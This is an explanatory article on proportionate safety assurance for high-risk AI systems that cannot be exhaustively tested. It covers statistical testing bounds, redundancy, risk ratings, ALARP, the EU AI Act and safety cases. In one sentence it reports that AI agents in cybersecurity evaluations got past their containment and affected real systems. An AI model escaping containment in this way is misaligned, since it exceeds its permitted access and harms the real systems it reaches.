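# Proportionate assurance for high-risk AI systems that cannot be exhaustively tested

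## Why can a high-risk AI system not be tested until it is proved safe?

Proportionate assurance is a way to decide whether an AI system is safe enough to use when nobody can test it in every situation it will encounter. *Assurance* means justified confidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and the evidence and reasoning behind it. It is proportionate when its effort and strictness increase with the severity and likelihood of possible harm. A program that steers a car through a city, or decides which X-rays a doctor looks at first, needs far more assurance than one that recommends films.

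Continued testing cannot provide that confidence for most high-risk systems, largely because of arithmetic. Engineers worked out the reasons for aircraft and reactor software by the early 1990s, and the same reasons apply to AI with little change.

### What a safety claim is about

Safety engineers count *demands*, which are occasions on which the system must act correctly. The *failure probability per demand* is the chance that the system fails on one demand drawn from real use. The *operating conditions*, which engineers call the "operational design domain", are the stated places, users, tasks and circumstances in which the operator allows the system to work.

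| | Driverless taxi | Software that reads chest X-rays | Customer-support chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| One demand | One trip | One scan | One conversation about a disputed bill |
| Operating conditions | Mapped streets of one city, no snow | Adult patients, one make of scanner, a radiologist checking | One firm's customers, no power to change accounts |
| A failure | A crash that injures someone | A missed tumour | Wrong billing advice, or a leak of private data |
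| Failure probability per demand | Share of ordinary trips with such a crash | Share of ordinary scans with a missed tumour | Share of ordinary conversations with such an error |

The phrase "drawn from real use" matters because the same software can have different failure probabilities for different users. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, writes the failure probability as a weighted sum, p = Σ P(x)·F(x), where P(x) is how often demand x turns up in use, and F(x) is 1 if the system fails on it and 0 if it does not. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. A user with 90% of the first kind and 10% of the second would see about 13% errors, and a user with an even mix would see about 27%. A bare statement that a system "is safe" omits both the pattern of use and the failure probability,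 which is why the National Research Council calls for explicit claims in *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007).

### Obstacles to testing everything

The most familiar obstacle is the number of possible inputs. Suppose a tester describes a street scene by 20 features, each with ten possible values. That makes 10²⁰ scenes, and a simulator running a million of them every second would need about three million years. A bridge engineer doesn't have to test every load, because a beam that holds ten tonnes will also hold nine. Software has no such continuity. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, attribute its failures to particular, non-obvious combinations of events rather than to an excess of some identifiable stress. Language models are an extreme case. Zhao cites an experiment in which the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, a small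 older model, changed by up to 76 percentage points when the researchers changed a prompt's format but not its meaning.

Testers cannot try every input, but they can draw a random sample of demands from real use and estimate the failure probability from it. However, high-risk uses require failure rates so low that a sample of any practical size will usually contain no failures.

Testing can also cause harm. A car being tested on a public road can hit someone, and *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites cybersecurity evaluations in which AI agents got past their containment and affected real systems.

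Delaying a system that would prevent harm also leaves people exposed to that harm. Road crashes killed 32,719 people in the United States in 2013. If driverless cars were 20% safer and could replace every human driver at once, each year of delay would lead to about 6,500 more deaths. Replacement could not happen that quickly, so the real number would be smaller, but not zero. Littlewood and Strigini similarly argue that surgeons make mistakes often enough that a moderately dependable surgical robot could lower the risk.

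AI systems also keep changing. Pan and colleagues argue that a reliability claim needs measured results for the exact configuration in use, and that a new prompt, model or tool may invalidate the old evidence. If testing takes ten years, the tested version will no longer be in use when the results arrive. A repair can also introduce a fault worse than the one it removes. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the only way to become confident that it has not is to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure.

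### The zero-failure bound

How much can a tester conclude from the best possible result, a run of n demands with no failure? If the failure probability is p and the demands are independent, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high p makes a clean run unlikely. By convention, the tester rejects every value of p that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The boundary lies where

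(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

The last step works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Rearranging gives an upper limit on p of about 3/n. Medical statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication and might assume its risk was zero.

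At 95% confidence, 3,000 clean tests support the claim that the failure probability is no worse than about 1 in 1,000. A claim of 1 in a million takes three million clean tests. Modest claims need far fewer tests. Zhao imagines a firm that will accept a billing chatbot only if serious failures affect fewer than 2.5% of conversations, at 95% confidence, and 119 clean conversations would be enough.

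The 95% describes the test procedure. A system with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 demands would pass a 3,000-demand test about 5% of the time. Passing does not mean that a system has a 95% chance of having a lower failure rate, because that chance also depends on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand.

The test can also reject good systems. A system that fails once in 3,000 demands, three times better than the target, would complete 3,000 demands without a failure only 37% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would need a true failure rate of about 1 in 28,000. If the test plan allows one failure, supporting the same claim takes about 4,700 demands instead of 3,000.

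All of this assumes that the tests resemble real use, that someone judges each outcome correctly, that the system stays the same, and that the demands are independent. The last assumption often fails without anyone noticing. Suppose 30 users supply 100 conversations each, and the chatbot either handles a given user's problem every time or never does. The 3,000 conversations then provide only 30 independent pieces of evidence, and the bound is about 1 in 10.

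### Driving to a verdict

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND, 2016) applied the bound to driverless cars, with a mile driven as the unit of exposure. With human drivers, the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Putting p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ into the formula gives 275 million miles without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

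| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles, 2013 | Miles without one, to show a rate no worse | Miles to show a rate 20% better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

The 275 million miles are a minimum. They would show only that the cars are no worse than people, and a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths over that distance, so it would almost always fail the test.

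Showing a modest improvement takes far more driving, because the tester must tell two similar death rates apart. Suppose the cars are 20% safer than human drivers. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the cars about 43. But chance alone moves a count of 43 by roughly its square root, 6.6, in either direction. For 95% confidence, the gap must be 1.645 times that, or about 11 deaths. That is the average gap over 5 billion miles, so a fleet that was 20% safer would still fall short half the time. Kalra and Paddock calculate that raising its chance of success to 80% would take more than 11 billion miles, or over 500 years of driving for the 100 cars.

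The number of miles needed is n = λ(z₁ + z₂)²/(λ₀ − λ)², where λ₀ is the human rate, λ is the rate for the cars, z₁ is 1.645 for 95% confidence and z₂ is 0.842 for an 80% chance of success. Because the gap between the two rates is squared, halving the improvement roughly quadruples the miles. An improvement of 5% would take 215 billion miles.

These figures understate the difficulty of road testing in one respect, because they treat the human death rate as fixed and known. In 1994 it was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles, so the benchmark can change during the test. The figures can also overstate the difficulty, because they ignore evidence from before the first mile, which can reduce the distance needed. Tests for injuries and crashes require far fewer miles than tests for deaths, and a robotaxi fleet can easily drive a few million miles, but road testing cannot directly answer the question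 about deaths in advance.

### One failure in a billion hours

US guidance for civil airliners sets an even stricter target, calling for catastrophic failure conditions to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. *Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) shows how such a target can be derived. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about 10 million hours. If engineers identify ten potentially catastrophic failures in each of ten subsystems and want none of them to occur in the life of the fleet, each failure can have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per hour.

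That claim requires three billion failure-free hours under the zero-failure bound, or about 340,000 years of testing on a single machine. Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, published a similar calculation in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They assumed a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in 10 billion hours of operation. With ten copies tested in parallel, the expected wait for the first failure is 114,155 years. With 10,000 copies it is still 114 years, and a single failure is too little data for a reliable estimate.

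Even with debugging, testing can take impractically long. As programmers fix faults, a statistician can fit a trend to the falling failure rate and project it forward. Butler and Finelli did this for a program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 during debugging. On the fitted trend, the program would reach the aviation target after 23 repairs, but finding the twenty-third fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

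Littlewood and Strigini explain that testing has diminishing returns because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. The remaining faults rarely cause failures, so they take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability only slightly. After 40 failures in one military command system they examined, the total time on test was 22 times the average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio was 70.

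Their own central argument starts from an observer with no prior knowledge of the program. After the program has run for a period t₀ without failure, this observer's probability that it will survive a further period t is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, the probability is one half for another 1,000 hours and about 1 in 1,000 for another million. An observer may start with a more favourable belief. But to conclude after 1,000 hours of testing that the program will probably last a million, the observer must have believed very nearly that before the test, which has therefore contributed almost nothing.

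Littlewood and Strigini examined what evidence could justify such a strong belief. A development team's record helps a little. If its method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer who initially knew nothing about the method's success rate should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten straight successes, there is still a 1 in 12 chance that the next product misses its target. A mathematical proof of correctness can contain errors, and it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. Combining all these kinds of evidence justifies a stronger claim than any one of them alone, but Littlewood and Strigini judged that the claim would still fall far short of the aviation target.

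### Why redundant versions do not escape

Hardware engineers achieve extreme reliability by duplicating components. Software developers could try the same approach by having three teams write the same program separately, running all three versions, and taking the majority answer. If each version has a one-in-a-million probability p of failing on an input, and the failures are independent, the probability that two or more fail on the same input is about 3p², or three in a trillion. Testers would then only need to show that each version fails on no more than one input in a million.

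The argument depends entirely on failures being independent, and experiments have contradicted that assumption. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, describes 27 versions of a missile-interception program, each written separately by a different programmer from the same specification. Across a million test inputs, the versions were individually very reliable, but they failed together substantially more often than they would if their failures were independent.

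This can happen even if the programmers did not copy one another, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are difficult, and each version independently fails on a tenth of those and never on the rest. Each version then fails on 1 input in 1,000. If failures were independent across all inputs, two versions would both fail on 1 input in a million. Instead, they both fail on 1% of a tenth of a tenth, or 1 input in 10,000, which is 100 times as often.

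Butler and Finelli argue that even if some set of redundant versions were independent enough, nobody could confirm it. If two of the three versions fail together, the vote fails, so the probability of a joint failure must be below the target for the whole system. Measuring that probability takes the same impossible test as before. In their example, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so independent versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, the system would fail about a thousand times as often as its designers thought, but a century of testing would most likely show no joint failure.

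AI can now produce extra versions at almost no cost, so researchers have returned to the question. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using 48 programs written by AI coding agents. They counted 429 inputs on which at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Voting still reduced average failures per million inputs from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three, and most groups had none. By the zero-failure bound, though, a million inputs without a failure support only a claim that the failure rate is below about 3 in a million.

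*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used twelve models and 224 programming problems, and found that voting among five versions of a program delivered 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have given. Models also share mistakes when they answer questions directly. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a 2026 benchmark of legal questions, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 of them scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared 38 models and found that choosing dissimilar ones reduces the overlap. Redundancy is therefore worth having, but multiplying the models' failure rates together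 does not give valid evidence of safety, because their failures are not independent.

### What remains possible

These results show that testing alone cannot prove a very low failure rate before a system goes into use. They do not show that any particular system is unsafe. An airliner's software may well meet the one-in-a-billion target, even though nobody can know that from tests.

How much tests can show depends on the system, the evidence and the budget, according to Littlewood and Strigini (2011). Looking back after two decades in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, they complained that other writers had wrongly credited them with a fixed limit of 1 failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. Rushby estimates that random testing can in practice demonstrate a failure rate of about 1 in 10,000, which is useful for many purposes. Testing can demonstrate far lower rates for systems that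 rarely have to act. Butler and Finelli calculate that testing to even their extreme target would take only 16 days for a system that faces one demand a month, if each test takes a tenth of a second. Faster computers have since made very long simulated tests practical, but these tests depend on whether the simulator is faithful and whether the program that checks the results is correct.

Designers can also rely less on the software. British nuclear guidance in the early 1990s told assessors never to assume a failure probability better than 1 in 10,000 per demand for safety-critical software, so separate protective equipment had to provide any further reliability needed. Rushby describes a related arrangement in which a very simple monitor watches a complex system and steps in when it detects danger. The figures for the two can be multiplied because the monitor's figure is the probability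 that it contains any fault at all, rather than how often it fails. If the main system fails once in 10,000 demands, and assessors put the chance of a flawed monitor at 1 in 1,000, the pair fails at most about once in 10 million demands. The 1 in 1,000 figure rests on proofs and expert judgement, however, and is believable only for a program small enough to verify, which excludes a large neural network.

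Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies, and regulation designed from the start to change as evidence comes in. Littlewood and Strigini also accept that some systems could enter service under a less demanding requirement. They add that this would be a social and political decision about acceptable risk, and they would prefer people to make it openly rather than overstate the technical evidence to justify it.

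## How much evidence does a given level of risk call for?

Engineers who build dangerous machinery rate each hazard first, and they must design, check and test more strictly when the rating is higher. They can use the rating to guide their work even when no test could confirm the final level of safety.

### Rating a hazard in a car

Carmakers follow ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. An engineer takes one function at a time and asks how it could go wrong. *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (2026) uses four categories of malfunction: the function is lost, does more than intended, does less than intended, or works intermittently. The engineer then pairs each malfunction with a driving situation and scores the pair on three scales.

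| Score | Severity of the harm | Exposure to the situation | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Almost never | Drivers in general can cope |
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very rare | At least 99% of drivers can avoid harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival likely | Under 1% of driving time | At least 90% can |
| 3 | Fatal injuries | 1% to 10% | Fewer than 90% can |
| 4 | – | Over 10% | – |

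As *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains, the three scores add up to an *automotive safety integrity level*, or ASIL. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest level, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower total, or a zero on any scale, gives no ASIL, and the carmaker's ordinary quality management is enough. The scores can be added because the scales are roughly logarithmic. One step of exposure or controllability is about a factor of ten, so adding scores is like multiplying the quantities they represent.

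*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) lists an airbag that inflates without a crash as ASIL D, failed brake lights as B, and the loss of both rear lights as A.

Now take an AI function, a neural network that detects pedestrians and applies the brakes, and suppose it misses someone. These scores are illustrative:

| Use | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Total | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
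| City car with an attentive driver | 3 | 4 | 1 | 8 | ASIL B |
| Driverless taxi on the same streets | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | ASIL D |
| Driverless depot vehicle below 10 mph, pedestrians kept out | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 | None |

The network could be identical in all three cases. Removing the driver raises the rating by two levels, because nobody is left to correct the mistake. Restricting speed and access lowers it again. If the depot vehicle were allowed to drive at 25 mph among pedestrians, its total would return to 10.

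A higher ASIL calls for more thorough design and test methods and for reviewers who are more independent. ISO 26262 also sets numerical targets for random hardware faults, but not for software. At ASIL D, random hardware faults must violate a safety goal less than once in 100 million hours.

### Targets in numbers

IEC 61508, the general standard for industrial electronic safety systems, assigns a band of failure rates to each of its four *safety integrity levels*, or SILs. It has one scale for equipment that acts no more than once a year, such as an emergency shutdown system, and another for equipment that acts often or continuously. The table also gives the amount of failure-free testing needed, under the zero-failure bound, to show with 95% confidence that a system is within each band.

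| Level | Failure probability per demand | Clean demands needed | Dangerous failures per hour | Clean running needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 30 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 300 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 34,000 years |

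The required safety integrity level (SIL) depends on how much protection a plant needs. Suppose the pressure in a tank would reach a dangerous level once in 10 years, and the operator can tolerate a burst once in 20,000 years. The shutdown system may then fail on no more than 1 demand in 2,000, which corresponds to SIL 3.

Developers of driving software can set targets in the same way. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) suggests a maximum crash rate for each class of injury, and engineers then divide that rate among situations. The chance of a hazardous event is the chance of the situation multiplied by the chance that the system behaves dangerously in it. If a child runs into the road once every 1,000 miles, and the target is at most one such collision every 10 million miles, the car may fail to stop at most once in 10,000 such occasions.

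### Evidence for a target that tests cannot show

Western civil aviation relies mainly on evidence that the developers worked well. Its software standard, DO-178C, sorts software into five levels by what a failure could do to the aircraft. Developers must meet 71 objectives for level A software, whose failure could be catastrophic, and 26 for level D. The level A objectives include tracing the code to written requirements and running tests that exercise every condition in every decision. Developers do not have to demonstrate a failure rate because, according to the aviation guidance, the available methods of estimating one cannot be trusted.

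Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation also asks for evidence of good development, which it calls "production excellence", and wants people independent of the developers to examine the finished product. Their *independent confidence-building measures* include analysing the code with separate tools, and statistical testing, which runs the system on thousands of simulated emergencies chosen at random to resemble real ones. Statistical testing is practical for a reactor's protection system because the system seldom has to act and testers can reach its reliability target. About 46,000 simulated demands without a failure would support a claim, at 99% confidence, that the system fails on no more than 1 in 10,000 demands.

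The aviation approach assumes that stricter development leads to lower failure rates, but nobody has measured that link at the highest level. Its best support is the long record of airline service, in which coding errors have rarely killed anyone. The British approach costs more, but it can expose a fault that everyone on the development side overlooked. It can still miss errors that developers and testers share. If the written requirements omit a type of emergency, the developers will not design for it and the testers may not simulate it.

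Evidence about how a system was developed is harder to use for AI than for ordinary software. *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2026) describes a "semantic gap", meaning that developers have no specification that gives the right output for each input. A reviewer can trace a line of ordinary code to the requirement it serves, but cannot point to the part of a neural network that recognises a child behind a parked van.

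ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adapts the car industry's rules to AI. ("PAS" stands for publicly available specification, an early form of standard.) Developers must derive requirements for the AI model, such as a limit on how often it misses a pedestrian at a given distance, from the safety goals of the whole vehicle. They must manage training and test data as a safety matter in its own right, look for the causes of the model's errors, and keep checking the model on the road. They must also combine the results into a reasoned argument that the vehicle is safe enough. The document sets no universal acceptable error rate, and Locherer and colleagues consider it a great challenge to turn a safety requirement into a measurable property of a model.

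### Rules for accepting the risk that remains

*Residual risk* is the risk left after all safeguards are in place. British law requires employers to make it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Under a 1949 judgment about a death in a coal mine, an employer may leave out a safeguard only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Britain's Health and Safety Executive generally treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for members of the public, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those limits, the operator must show that further safeguards would cost far too much for the risk they would remove.

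A stricter rule requires reducing risk "as far as possible", which, read literally, leaves out cost. French railways have instead required a new system to be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces. In 2017 a German government ethics commission took a similar view of automated driving, saying that licensing automated cars is justified only if they do less harm than human drivers.

The rules can lead to different decisions about the same safeguard. Suppose an extra sensor costs £1 million for a fleet of driverless taxis and would prevent an expected 0.2 deaths over the fleet's life. If a regulator values preventing one death at £2 million, the benefit is worth £400,000. Without the sensor, the fleet would cause six deaths over a distance in which human drivers would cause ten.

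| Rule | Must the operator fit the sensor? |
|---|---|
| Benefit must exceed cost | No: £400,000 is less than £1 million |
| As low as reasonably practicable | Yes, if "grossly disproportionate" means more than three times the benefit, since the cost is 2.5 times |
| As far as possible, read literally | Yes, even if it cost £50 million |
| No worse than the existing system | No: six deaths are fewer than ten |

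ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") sets no fixed multiple by which a safety measure's cost must exceed its benefit before an operator may reject it. The multiple therefore depends on the regulator, and British practice has tended to demand a larger one where the risk is greater. The comparative rule, which compares a system's total harm with that of whatever it replaces, is the easiest to explain, but the total can hide a change in who gets hurt. For example, a vehicle fleet that killed eight fewer passengers but four more pedestrians would pass, because total deaths would fall by four.

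### The dispute over Europe's AI Act

The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, required developers of high-risk systems to reduce risks "as far as possible". *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) called this unworkable because a developer can always add another safeguard and the draft did not say when to stop.

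The main evidence comes from medical devices, where the European Commission had already tried a similar rule. In 2010 it objected to an international standard that let manufacturers consider cost. The revised European version required risk reduction "without there being room for economic considerations". The organisations that certify devices then reported that they did not know when a manufacturer had done enough, and some consultants advised clients to put their cost calculations in a separate document. In practice, manufacturers could satisfy the rule by matching the "state of the art", which seems to have meant roughly what the rest of the industry was doing.

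The later medical device law at least does not require safeguards that would worsen the balance of benefit and risk. For example, a manufacturer need not make an electric surgical tool so weak that it no longer works. The draft AI Act omitted that qualification. Fraser and Bello y Villarino recommended ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") or a similar test of reasonableness, which would weigh the likelihood and severity of harm against the cost of a precaution and any loss of usefulness.

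Fraser and Bello y Villarino also considered the case for the stricter wording. Companies have a financial interest in deciding that a safeguard costs too much, and "as far as possible" is a warning that regulators will resist. Judges already find it hard to weigh such values, and engineers have less authority to do so. Fraser and Bello y Villarino replied that the strict wording still requires these judgements but leaves them to technical standards bodies, which have little experience of human rights and give the public little say. They proposed that regulators and affected people should help set the limits, and that doubts should count in favour of precaution.

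The final Act is a compromise. The consolidated text, on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, requires developers to reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible". The risk that remains, both from each hazard and from the system overall, must be "judged to be acceptable". Parliament had proposed "reasonably judged to be acceptable", but the final text omits "reasonably" there. Developers need to identify only known and "reasonably foreseeable" risks. Lawyers still disagree about what the text allows. Some believe that a developer may stop when the next safeguard would cost more than the harm it prevents. Others doubt that a system's usefulness can excuse a higher risk, because the Act's risk rules hardly mention benefits.

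### What the Act requires, and when

The Act sorts uses of AI into four tiers, which the European Commission illustrates as follows.

| Tier | Examples | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Social scoring, collecting face images indiscriminately from the internet | Banned | February 2025; the ban on "nudification" apps from December 2026 |
| High risk | CV sorting, credit scoring, robot-assisted surgery | Risk management, testing, records, human oversight | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
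| Transparency risk | Chatbots, deepfakes | Tell people that they are dealing with AI | August 2026 |
| Minimal risk | Spam filters, video games | None | – |

An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 set the later dates for high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act leaves cars and aircraft largely to their own safety laws, so Article 9 does not apply directly to a driverless taxi. General-purpose models have separate rules.

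Article 9 makes risk management a cycle that continues as long as the system is in use. The developer identifies foreseeable risks, estimates them under intended use and foreseeable misuse, reviews them against data gathered after release, and adopts safeguards. Where possible, the developer must design a risk out before relying on controls or on warnings and training.

Article 9 requires testing before release, which may include trials in real conditions. The developer must measure the results against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance. Setting a threshold first stops a company from choosing one that its system has already met, but Article 9 does not specify a number. *Assessing High-Risk Systems* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) similarly notes that the meaning of phrases such as "appropriate accuracy" depends on the use and its risks. Two companies could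 therefore choose thresholds that differ by a factor of ten for similar products, and each would have to persuade an assessor that its own was right.

### Joining partial evidence in a safety case

Developers can set out that reasoning in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It starts with a *claim*, such as "this software is safe enough to read chest X-rays at this hospital". An *argument* divides the claim into smaller ones and explains why together they are enough to support it. *Evidence*, such as a test result, supports each of the smallest claims. A *defeater* is a doubt that, if correct, would undermine the conclusion.

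Suppose a hospital wants software to clear normal chest X-rays so that no doctor has to read them. The hospital will accept a missed tumour on no more than 1 scan in 1,000. The testers have only 100 scans that contain a tumour, and the software finds every one. By the zero-failure bound, they can say with 95% confidence that it misses no more than about 3% of tumours. In the hospital's chest clinic, 1 scan in 20 shows a tumour, so the software could still miss one on 0.05 × 0.03 = 0.15% of scans, or 1 in 667, which is more than the hospital will accept.

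The hospital could narrow its claim to routine check-ups, where only 1 scan in 200 shows a tumour. The same calculation then gives 0.015%, or about 1 scan in 6,700. Stettinger, Weissensteiner and Khastgir (2024), in *Trustworthiness Assurance Assessment for High-Risk AI-Based Systems*, similarly restrict operating conditions to deal with residual risk.

Alternatively, the hospital could use the software in the clinic and have a radiologist read the scans that it clears. To reach the target, the radiologist must catch at least a third of the tumours that the software misses, since 0.15% × ⅔ = 0.1%. A faint tumour may escape both the software and the radiologist, so a good general record is not enough to show this. The testers therefore mix ordinary scans with 60 on which an earlier version of the software missed a tumour. Radiologists find 39 of the 60 tumours, which supports a catch rate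 of at least half with 95% confidence. The bound on missed tumours falls to 0.075%, or about 1 scan in 1,300. Each of the two bounds has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the combined result holds with at least 90% confidence.

Both solutions depend on assumptions that an assessor should try to defeat:

| Claim | Possible defeater | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| The software misses no more than 3% of tumours at check-ups | People without symptoms have smaller tumours than the test patients | A new test on tumours found at check-ups |
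| 1 check-up scan in 200 shows a tumour | Doctors start sending patients with symptoms to check-ups | Regular counts, with a limit that stops use |
| Radiologists catch half of the software's misses | They look less carefully at scans marked "clear" | A repeat test with the software's verdict on display |
| The old version's misses resemble the new one's | The new version misses only the faintest tumours | A test on new misses as they come to light |

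A developer must also avoid narrowing the claim to fit the test. If the software had failed on three scans from portable machines, the hospital could exclude those machines, but it would then need a fresh sample because it could not count the remaining scans as a clean test.

UL 4600, an American standard for driverless vehicles and similar products, is built around the safety case. It gives developers long lists of hazards and questions that the safety case must address, and requires an independent assessment, but does not prescribe a number of test miles. It also calls for *safety performance indicators*, measurements that show whether a claim still holds in use. Locherer and colleagues give the example of an alarm that goes off when a system fails to detect a person in five successive video frames.

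### Objections to safety cases and ratings

Nancy Leveson warned in 2011 that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, because people who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She recommended that they try to show that it is unsafe. *Assurance 2.0*, a method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed in 2020, makes the search for counterevidence part of the case. The people writing the case must look for defeaters (reasons it might be wrong), record them, and continue until no remaining doubt could credibly change the decision.

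Assessors must also ask how likely the same evidence would be if the claim were false. Suppose a company's own reviewers would approve 95% of safe systems, but also 80% of unsafe ones. Their approval would raise an assessor's confidence in a system's safety from 50% to only 54%. An independent test that passed 95% of safe systems and 10% of unsafe ones would raise it to 90%. These percentages are hard to know and are often expert guesses.

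A safety case can also become paperwork that takes the place of scrutiny. In 2006 a fire destroyed a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger that probably caused the fire. Those who prepared and checked it had widely assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for decades, and they had left about 40% of the identified hazards open. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, so that the people responsible for the aircraft could understand and use them, and he suggested calling them "risk cases". This is a reasonable answer to the failure he investigated, though little research compares accident rates with and without safety cases.

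The objection to risk ratings is that engineers assign them before anyone knows the risk. Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS, software that could push down the nose of its 737 MAX, as "major" in normal flight, two steps below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had not tested how pilots would react to the many simultaneous alarms that a faulty sensor could set off. Because the rating was low, MCAS received less of the scrutiny that might have exposed the mistaken assumption.

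Language models do not yet rate hazards reliably. In *SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark of hazard ratings for cars, a few fixed rules outscored 5 of 18 language-model configurations on the final Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL). The rules scored 0.171, and the best configuration, which used OpenAI's since-superseded GPT-5.5, scored 0.261.

A rating can also be misleading when every score is right. *Safety Verification for Evasive Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Vehicles with Enhanced Resolutions* (2024) examines emergency manoeuvres a car would use only when a crash is imminent. Those situations are so rare that their exposure scores are very low, so the function may receive ASIL A or no ASIL, even though a life may depend on it. The paper therefore sets its safety goals without the rating, by weighing the injuries a violent manoeuvre could prevent against the danger of the manoeuvre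 itself.

Defenders of ratings answer that a rating is a starting point, which engineers should set high when in doubt and change as they learn more. Article 9 supports this by requiring developers to reassess risks using data from real use. Developers can also test the assumption that lowers a rating the most before the system is in use. For the pedestrian detector with an attentive driver, a few hundred simulator trials could show whether at least 99% of drivers would brake in time, as the rating assumes.

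## Which situations should be tested when only a few can be?

Once an operator has set a target, testers must decide how to use a limited number of tests. The simplest method is to sample randomly from real use, which does not require anyone to guess where the system is weak. However, most of the tests then go to situations that the system handles easily.

Suppose 99% of the situations a driverless car meets are ordinary, and it fails in one in a million of them. The other 1% are hard, and it fails in one in a hundred of those. Its overall failure probability is 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about 1 in 9,900, and nearly all of that comes from the hard situations. Yet 10,000 random tests would include only about 100 hard situations, and there is a 36% chance that the car would pass all 10,000.

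*Risk-based sampling* means testing more often where failure is likelier or worse, and then correcting the estimate for that choice.

### Dividing the tests among groups

In *stratified sampling*, testers divide situations into groups, measure the failure rate in each, multiply each rate by the group's share of real use, and add the results. The multiplication is essential because the overall failure rate in testing depends on how many tests come from each group. If half the tests in this example were hard, about 0.5% of all tests would fail, which is 50 times the true rate.

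The variance of the combined estimate, which measures its likely error, is Σ W²σ²/n. W is a group's share of use, n is the number of tests it receives, and σ is the spread (standard deviation) of its outcomes. For a pass-or-fail test, σ = √(f(1 − f)), where f is the group's failure rate. One more test in a group lowers the variance by about W²σ²/n². The best division of tests makes this reduction equal in every group, which happens when n is proportional to W × σ. Jerzy Neyman published this rule in 1934.

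| | Ordinary situations | Hard situations |
|---|---|---|
| Share of use (W) | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Failure rate (f) | 0.000001 | 0.01 |
| Spread of outcomes (σ) | 0.001 | 0.0995 |
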